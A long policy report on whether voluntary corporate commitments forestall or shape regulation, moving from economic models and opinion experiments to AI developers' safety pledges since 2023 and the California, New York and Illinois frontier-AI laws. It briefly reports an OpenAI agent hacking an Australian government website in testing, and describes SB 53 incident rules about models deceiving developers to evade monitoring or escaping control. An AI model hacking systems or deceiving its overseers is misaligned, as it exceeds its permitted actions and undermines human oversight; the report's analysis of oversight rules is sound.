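In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that factories had to report. Some economists thought companies might have taken the request as a sign that regulation was coming.

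These results fit the idea that a threat of regulation makes firms act, but they could have other explanations. Companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out, and those whose prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. These companies may have feared bad publicity or their own shareholders more than a new law. States with better-educated residents may also have more modern factories, regardless of what environmentalists there do. Most importantly, the economists measured emissions and not legislation, so their data bear on whether a threat of law produces voluntary action, but not on whether that action then prevented any laws.

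### Exceeding the rules to invite a stricter one

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, started from cases that are hard to explain as attempts to forestall regulation. Firms often exceed the rules shortly before they become stricter, and some openly ask for the stricter rules. His examples are DuPont and the oil company Arco.

His explanation combines a firm's incentive to raise its rivals' costs with the government's lack of information. Two firms can make a product by a harmful method or by a cleaner, more expensive one. One firm is better at the clean method. Both firms know how much the clean method costs, but the government does not, and it thinks a low cost is too unlikely to justify a rule.

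A rule that raises a firm's costs can still increase its profit. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price starts at 30 and falls by 1 for each unit they sell between them. The harmful method costs nothing. The clean method costs the better-prepared firm 2 per unit and its rival 7 if it is cheap, or 4 and 9 if it is expensive. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces.

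| Situation | Prepared firm's yearly profit | Rival's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the harmful method | 100 | 100 |
| Clean method is cheap, only the prepared firm uses it | 75 | 114 |
| Clean method is cheap, law requires it of both | 121 | 36 |
| Clean method is expensive, only the prepared firm uses it | 54 | 128 |
| Clean method is expensive, law requires it of both | 107 | 28 |

When the clean method is cheap, the law raises the prepared firm's profit from 100 to 121, because its rival's costs rise by more and the firm takes over some of the rival's sales. Customers pay 13 per unit instead of 10. Whether the law is good policy depends on how much harm it prevents. If preventing the harm is worth 120 a year, the law is worthwhile when the clean method is cheap but not when it is expensive.

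The prepared firm wants the law whether the clean method is cheap or expensive, so the government has no reason to believe the firm when it says the method is cheap. But the government can infer that the method is cheap if the firm adopts it voluntarily. Suppose the firm does so for one year and expects a law to follow for three. If the method is cheap, the firm loses 25 in the first year and then gains 21 a year, for a total gain of 38. If the method is expensive, it loses 46 and recovers only about 20. The firm would therefore go first only if the method were cheap.

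Voluntary action is a less reliable signal that a clean method is inexpensive when the firm has more to gain from the resulting law. If the law would last ten years, a prepared firm could profit from adopting the method early even if it were expensive. Denicolò showed that firms may therefore exceed the rules even when a stricter rule would do more harm than good, so a government that tightened the rules every time would sometimes make a mistake.

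The two models reach different results partly because each leaves out the motive that matters in the other. Maxwell and colleagues assumed identical firms, so none could gain by burdening the rest. Denicolò's model has no citizens' groups to appease, and its government wants the best policy but lacks one fact. Both motives are usually present to some degree in real industries. A law that follows voluntary action does not show which motive was at work, because an attempt to forestall regulation can fail or only weaken the law. Whether the firm asked for the law is better evidence, but it can also mislead. For example, DuPont supported a treaty partly because it feared a stricter American rule.

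### Delay

Voluntary action can also affect when a law arrives. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modeled a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who finds it costly to write and administer rules. In this war of attrition, each side loses by waiting but hopes that another will give in first. If the firm might restrain itself, the regulator can save the expense of a rule by waiting, and the firm may wait to see whether the regulator will act. The possibility of self-regulation therefore saves administrative costs but causes delay.

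Egorov and Harstad found that who benefits from private campaigning depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, a firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and campaigning helps activists and hurts the firm. When a regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to forestall a law, and the effects are reversed. They thought these results were consistent with the greater use of boycotts and self-regulation in the United States and of public regulation in Europe.

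The delay in this model can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. US officials were in much the same position as the model's regulator in 2010, when they issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening instead of a rule.

### Experiments on activists, voters and officials

The models include the assumption that voluntary action changes how much people want a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They asked people whether the US government should adopt a strict environmental rule, described a voluntary program by the industry, and asked again.

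Five of the six proposed rules were bans: on selling bluefin tuna, on genetically modified foods, on a class of insecticides suspected of killing bees, on plastic food packaging, and on wind turbines where they might endanger birds. The sixth would have required all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

The researchers varied whether all the companies or only half joined the program, and whether the program was ambitious or modest. In the question about cars, for example, companies promised at least 50 miles per gallon in the ambitious program and 40 in the modest one. Existing rules already required an average of close to 40. Each person then saw a second version of the question in which the share of companies taking part changed.

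Malhotra and colleagues put these questions to two groups of activists, to 1,708 American adults and to government officials. The activists were supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and people who had signed a petition on climate change. The table gives the change in support for regulation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges show how the result varied depending on whether people saw an issue first, second or third.

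| Group | All firms, ambitious | All firms, modest | Half of firms, ambitious | Half of firms, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 Audubon supporters | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| 1,722 petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| 923 officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Voluntary programs reduced support for regulation even among people who had already campaigned for environmental laws. Ambitious programs had a larger effect on these activists, but modest ones still had well over half as much. The general public hardly distinguished between the two. In two follow-up experiments in 2018, with about 2,000 people each, participants again responded to how many companies joined, not to how much the companies did.

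A second survey, of 608 officials, examined participation more closely. Support for regulation fell by 4 or 5 points when 75 percent of companies joined a voluntary program, by 7 to 11 points when 95 percent joined, and by 12 to 16 points when all of them did. A few holdouts could therefore reduce the political benefit of the program for the companies that joined.

The difference between participation by half an industry and by all of it may be smaller in practice than in the table. People who saw both versions could compare them, and a program with half the firms looks worse beside one with all of them. When Malhotra and colleagues kept only each person's first issue and first program, participation by half the firms reduced support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters and by 4 among officials, compared with 17 to 19 and 9 points for participation by all firms. These smaller samples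 may be closer to real life on this point, because a legislator normally hears about the program that exists and not about a hypothetical version with twice as many companies. The petition signers, however, still reacted little to participation by half the firms.

Asking people the same question twice may prompt them to change their answers. In the 2018 follow-ups, some participants were therefore asked only once, and the results were about the same. Participants were also told about an imaginary program and had no reason to doubt that companies would carry it out, whereas an official considering a real program might remember earlier promises. Only 9 percent of the officials invited to the first survey completed it, and 6 percent of those invited to the second. Most of the respondents worked in local government, so the results are weak evidence about members of Congress. Officials who view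 a rule less favorably might also still vote for it.

### When company practice increases support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reached a different result. They asked whether the public became more or less willing to require practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free egg production after companies adopted them. People might conclude from a company's decision that the private sector was already handling the problem, or that there was a problem worth regulating.

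Dana and Nadler found in two studies that an announced change in corporate practice can increase public support for a law, but that the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They suggested that legislators might use companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

A chief executive's endorsement alone may not change politicians' views. Poliquin and Hou (2023), in *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*, ran an experiment with 514 elected local politicians and found that chief executives' support for specific police reforms had no effect on the politicians' views. This is a weak test of corporate influence on safety rules, since chief executives have no special knowledge of policing and give up nothing by commenting on it. But the result fits Denicolò's reasoning that a government should learn more from what a firm does at its own expense than from what it recommends.

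### Why the findings differ

The most important difference between the two sets of opinion experiments is probably the law people had in mind. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require what companies had already begun doing. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went much further than the voluntary program, such as a ban on plastic packaging when companies had offered to use recycled plastic. Both results can be true, because a company's practice may make people more willing to require that practice of everyone and less interested in anything stricter. If so, voluntary action would both encourage laws that codify it and forestall stricter ones. American privacy law developed roughly this way, with statutes that required privacy notices but few that limited what companies could collect.

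Whether voluntary action forestalls regulation also depends on how many companies take part. If every company joins a program, no holdouts remain for a law to target. If only some join, the holdouts strengthen the case for a law, and the companies that joined have a commercial reason to support it. Forestalling regulation is therefore more plausible when an industry acts together, as carmakers did in Europe and the United States. Denicolò's model better fits a single firm that moves ahead of its competitors.

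The effect of voluntary action also depends on why there is no law yet. If legislators have not acted because they fear a rule would be too expensive, a firm that voluntarily does what the rule would require and stays profitable removes that obstacle. If they already know the rule is affordable but nobody is pressing for it, the same practice mainly gives people another reason not to press. These explanations are plausible, but no single experiment has tested them together. The studies differed in their topics, questions and participants, and political orientation may account for part of the difference in their results.

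### How far the results apply to AI

None of these experiments was about AI, so their relevance depends on which of their conditions hold for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The most obvious difference is that there are only a handful of these developers, so they can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of factories can. The public accord that several of them signed at the White House in September 2026 resembles the programs that most reduced support for regulation. The officials' answers suggest that a joint accord should weaken demand for a law more than one company's policy would, but less if some important developers stay out.

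Maxwell and colleagues could not say in general whether having more firms in an industry makes it easier or harder to forestall regulation. Fewer firms can coordinate more easily, but the number of firms also affects how hard each side lobbies, and so how much the industry must offer. They cited an earlier study that found voluntary pollution cuts were more common in industries not dominated by a few firms.

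The assumption that voluntary measures are irreversible and visible fits AI badly. A factory that installs cleaner equipment will probably go on using it, and outsiders can measure its emissions. An AI company can rewrite its safety policy, and outsiders often have to rely on the company's own account of how it tests a model. The argument that citizens gain when voluntary action forestalls a law is therefore much weaker for AI, because they may give up the law in exchange for a promise that the company does not keep. Citizens may still react just as strongly to voluntary action, because in the experiments people responded to a description of a program, and many paid little attention to how much it would achieve.

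Partial precautions may also do less good for AI than for pollution. In the example, 7 units of abatement provide 70 percent of the benefit of 10. If the danger is that one careless developer releases an AI model that helps someone cause a disaster, much of the risk may remain even if most other developers are careful. The people at risk would include many who never bought the product and had no say in whether to campaign, and the welfare calculation does not count them.

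Other features of AI favor the signaling model. Legislators know little about what safety testing costs or whether it would slow useful work, so they can learn from a company that does the testing and still competes. Large developers can probably absorb such costs more easily than small ones, which may give them a reason to want a rule. But publishing a policy costs little, so a company sends a more convincing signal if it pays for outside testing or delays a profitable release. A company that found safety very expensive would be reluctant to do either.

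An experiment on AI would have to measure support separately for two laws, one that requires what leading developers already do and one that goes further. If the explanation based on the type of law is right, the same voluntary commitment could raise support for the first law and lower it for the second. A poll with only a general question about whether government should regulate AI would miss both effects.

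## AI companies' voluntary commitments since 2023 and how far they were kept

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the leading AI companies promised to test their models for severe dangers, protect them from theft and, in the worst case, withhold them. Governments had asked for most of these promises. The main exception was a policy Anthropic published in September 2023, and governments soon asked other companies for similar policies. The companies' compliance is harder to assess because they seldom promised to show the public what they had done.

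### Who asked for the promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms. The companies promised to red-team their models, meaning that they and outsiders would attack the models to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and pay outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society,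 and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than every model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not apply to a new model that was slightly weaker. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which suggests that they and the government both expected a law.

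In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which no government had asked for, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards as its models reached certain levels of ability. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, had developed the basic idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they pitched it to developers.

Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government made much the same request of leading developers, asking them to publish their safety policies in nine areas. One was "responsible capability scaling," close to the name Anthropic had used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies that responded. At the summit, eight companies also agreed to "deepen" access to their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

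At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A British press release, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, said the United Kingdom and South Korea had "secured" the commitments, including some from companies in China and the United Arab Emirates. The signers agreed to set up accountable governance structures and be open about their approach to safety. They also agreed to decide in advance which risks were intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations had joined by that February.

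Governments requested the commitments in Washington, Bletchley and Seoul, but a nonprofit and one company had supplied much of the content. The offshore drilling standard also had mixed origins, since regulators helped the industry write it. Lyon warned that a government may ask for voluntary commitments because it cannot pass a law. When a reporter asked the British technology department whether it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves," according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

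### How a safety framework works

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Developers have to plan for dangers that do not exist yet, since nobody knows exactly what next year's model will be able to do, so they use if-then commitments, as DuPont did. The "if" is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

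One of Anthropic's thresholds, for biology, was the point at which a model had enough scientific ability to help someone create dangerous weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Models below this threshold needed only a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but once a model passed it, the company had to apply the stricter ASL-3, which covered both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights.

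Anthropic tests each new model's biological abilities and compares the results with the threshold. A model that has crossed it must have the ASL-3 safeguards before release. Anthropic first activated these safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution. It could not show that its models had definitely crossed the threshold, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. To meet the standard, it had developed classifiers, separate programs that scan customers' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

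Anthropic's promise was more useful than DuPont's because it named a particular ability instead of "credible" evidence of harm, and described the safeguards that would follow. But Anthropic chose the tests, judged the results, and could rewrite the policy. It left the safeguards for much more capable models, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined and planned to fill them in later.

The promise to stop also had an exception. In its original proposal, METR suggested that a developer might continue past a threshold if less careful competitors were racing ahead and the developer had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic likewise warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

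### How the promises were supposed to influence others

Anthropic had hoped the policy would have four effects. Its staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and so finish them faster. Competitors would adopt similar policies, in what Anthropic called a "race to the top," and these might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Finally, governments would see the danger and coordinate a response by the time models needed safeguards too difficult for one company alone, such as resistance to misuse by a hostile state.

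Karnofsky thought of company policies partly as a way to try out rules before governments imposed them. A safeguard would be easier to require, politically and practically, if many developers had already adopted it or at least agreed that it mattered. He hoped that, given strong political will, legislators would treat company practice as a minimum and build on it, though if political will was weak, the voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get. He did not count on companies to pause AI development voluntarily, and such a pause was never one of his main goals.

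His argument resembles Denicolò's signaling model, but it assumes that company practice doesn't affect political will. If practice weakens support for stricter rules, as it did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, legislators might require the safeguards companies already have and nothing stricter.

Both accounts of these hopes were written in February 2026 by people responsible for the policy, who already knew how things had turned out. They are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than of what the policy caused. Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months." OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. By then, the British government had been asking for such policies for more than half a year. Competition and government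 pressure would each explain that timing. Anthropic later judged that only some of the four effects had occurred.

### Grading the White House commitments

The most detailed evidence on compliance concerns the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

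The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The results for individual indicators varied even more:

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
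| Report uses for which its models are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best where the promise suited their business. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also a way to advertise them. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is arithmetically impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent, which is more surprising because a company that offers such rewards has good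 reason to publicize them.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The first group had two more months to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises fitted the first group's ordinary business better. The membership of the groups supports this, since being a large developer of general-purpose models seems to have mattered more than signing early. Six of the first seven companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and they averaged 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the later group's average.

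A journalist at MIT Technology Review had already reached similar conclusions in 2024 by asking the first seven signers what they had done. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but there was less evidence that they shared information or reported publicly.

### What public documents cannot show

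A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Secrecy is also sometimes reasonable, since describing in detail how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The low score for security is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than the low score for rewarding outsiders.

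Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated audio and images, the best average of any commitment, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

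Part of the difficulty was that the wording left unclear what would count as proof that a company was, for example, "advancing privacy." The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of their judgments, which is not especially high for yes-or-no questions, since two people flipping coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, fit each company's role in the industry, and require a public report, for example six months after signing.

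Even perfect disclosure would not show what companies would have done without the commitments, which is the most important thing to know when judging the commitments' influence. A company that red-teamed its models in 2024 might have done so even if it had promised the White House nothing. The study measures whether behavior matched the commitments, so a company could score well by promising what it already did.

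The commitment made at Bletchley was easier to check because four major developers had agreed to let a particular government body, the British AI Safety Institute, test models before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to provide that access, as Computer Weekly noted just after the Seoul summit. That was less than six months after Bletchley, so it shows slow compliance, not necessarily refusal. By the end of the year OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the American institute examine their models, and these earned them their points for sharing information with government.

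Anyone can check whether a company has published the safety framework it promised in the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is nearly impossible to check, because it will be tested only when a company believes it has such a model, and a company that quietly cancels a project may never tell anyone why.

### The second White House accord

In June 2026 the American government again asked AI companies for commitments, when President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Participation was voluntary, and the government got no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

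The White House accord of September 29 followed a run of security incidents. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described heavy pressure from lawmakers and the public, and reported that OpenAI had revealed the previous week that its agent hacked an Australian government website during testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. They promised internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop it from hacking into other systems. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed.

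Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord soon had deadlines, which the White House AI task force and the companies agreed on December 3 for four of its goals. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that internal safety teams and arrangements with outside evaluators were due by December 31, and internal controls and independent review committees by January 31, 2027. The companies are to hire auditors themselves as the outside evaluators, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

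The deadlines correct one fault that Wang and colleagues found in the earlier promises, because a company without an auditor by the end of the year will clearly have broken its promise. Outsiders may still learn little about what the auditors find. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

People outside government have also asked AI companies for promises. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed ten principles for "responsible development" of AI that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse could not establish whether the principles were binding.

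### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Both governments and companies signed it and made promises. The text appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The firmest new promise is that developers will have mechanisms to stop any model operations under their control, including during training and internal use. The 2023 White House text and much of the early discussion had focused on what companies should do before releasing a model to the public, but a model can also cause problems inside a company. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

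Their promise on outside testing is much looser. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements." A developer that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could sign this without changing its practices.

The signers jointly commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized. This commitment adds little where a standard is already law and nothing where a country has no standard. The signers also plan a common framework for evaluating models, a public collection of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognize a need for laws that specify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

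The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but it sets no deadlines and does not repeat their central promise to set limits on risk and hold back any model that exceeds them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as too weak.

The list of signers changed within a day. On November 9, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration was open to new endorsements. The Dutch list of November 10 added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list.

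The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were evidently willing to make safety promises in some settings. No Chinese company joined either agreement, whereas at least one had joined the Seoul commitments. These gaps limit how much safety the Paris Call can provide. They may also make it less likely to forestall regulation, since in the experiments, programs with many holdouts did less to reduce support for a law.

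## From company safety frameworks to law in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

The Paris Call let developers decide how much outside scrutiny to accept, but some legislatures have given them less choice. In September 2025, California became the first US state to require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act and uses a voluntary code to explain what the Act requires of them.

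Much of this law describes what leading companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares six state bills with other sets of rules. It concludes that bills that "mirror industrial practice" passed, while the strictest ones failed. Illinois fits this conclusion least well, because its law requires developers to hire independent auditors every year.

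### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The first version would have required developers to determine that a powerful model "lacks hazardous capabilities" before releasing it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which looks back at the earlier bill, before training began a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk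 of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a model covered by the bill.

If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

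Industry groups argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and several prominent members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, agreed. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot shut down copies other people have made. The legislature still passed the bill with broad support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

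In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

The law he signed a year later does little about his main complaint. It has the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies with large revenues. It requires a state department to recommend better definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The duties that industry had objected to changed far more between the two bills. Industry's objections therefore seem to explain the final law better than the reasons in the veto message do.

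### The expert report and the cuts to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, to propose a better approach. In their June 2025 report, they recommended that developers disclose how they manage risk, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders evaluate their models. They compared AI developers, who know the most about their products' dangers, to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer.

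Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and he revised it to match the report. An Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, and approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called it a "nascent industry."

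In early September 2025, amendments meant "to address opposition concerns" took the audits out again. They also:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation;
- raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

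Anthropic supported SB 53. After Newsom signed it on September 29, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, but neither had publicly championed it. Trade associations that represent some of the big developers, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had asked Newsom to veto it. This makes it hard to tell which companies opposed the law, because a company can speak well of a bill while its trade association lobbies against it.

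### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer." It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Outsiders can only estimate how many models cross the computing threshold. Caroli and Mehta cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above it in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no model had reached the threshold, but also that the law applies to five to eight companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These statements are unlikely to both be right, because the law covers a company only if it has trained such a model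 or started to.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

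A company must explain in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no standard for any of them. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but it can decide not to use outside evaluators.

Once the framework is public, however, the company has to follow it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If it finds that a new model has this ability and releases it without the safeguards, the state attorney general can sue. California law thus makes if-then commitments enforceable, but companies decide which capabilities require safeguards and what those safeguards are.

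A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can weaken a safeguard as long as it explains why, and the law sets no standard for judging the reason.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. The "system cards" that companies already publish with new models can serve this purpose. The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

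**Incidents.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, and theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. One kind of incident counts even if nobody is hurt: a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

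Only the attorney general can sue, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large. The same maximum applies to false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The legislature wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks," which is unusually direct evidence that lawmakers based the law's main duty on company practice. It added that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, which was its reason for making reporting compulsory.

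### New York before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill was much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, gave them 72 hours to report safety incidents, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

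The act then went to Governor Kathy Hochul, who under New York practice could negotiate changes as a condition of signing. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AI companies urged that the act follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul opened the talks with a text that copied the California law "nearly verbatim," City & State (2025) reported, and legislators won back a few stronger terms. She signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

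The amended act no longer bans unreasonably risky releases and has no audit requirement, though accounts differ on when that requirement was removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists it among the duties in the original act, whereas MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in the bill as first introduced. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

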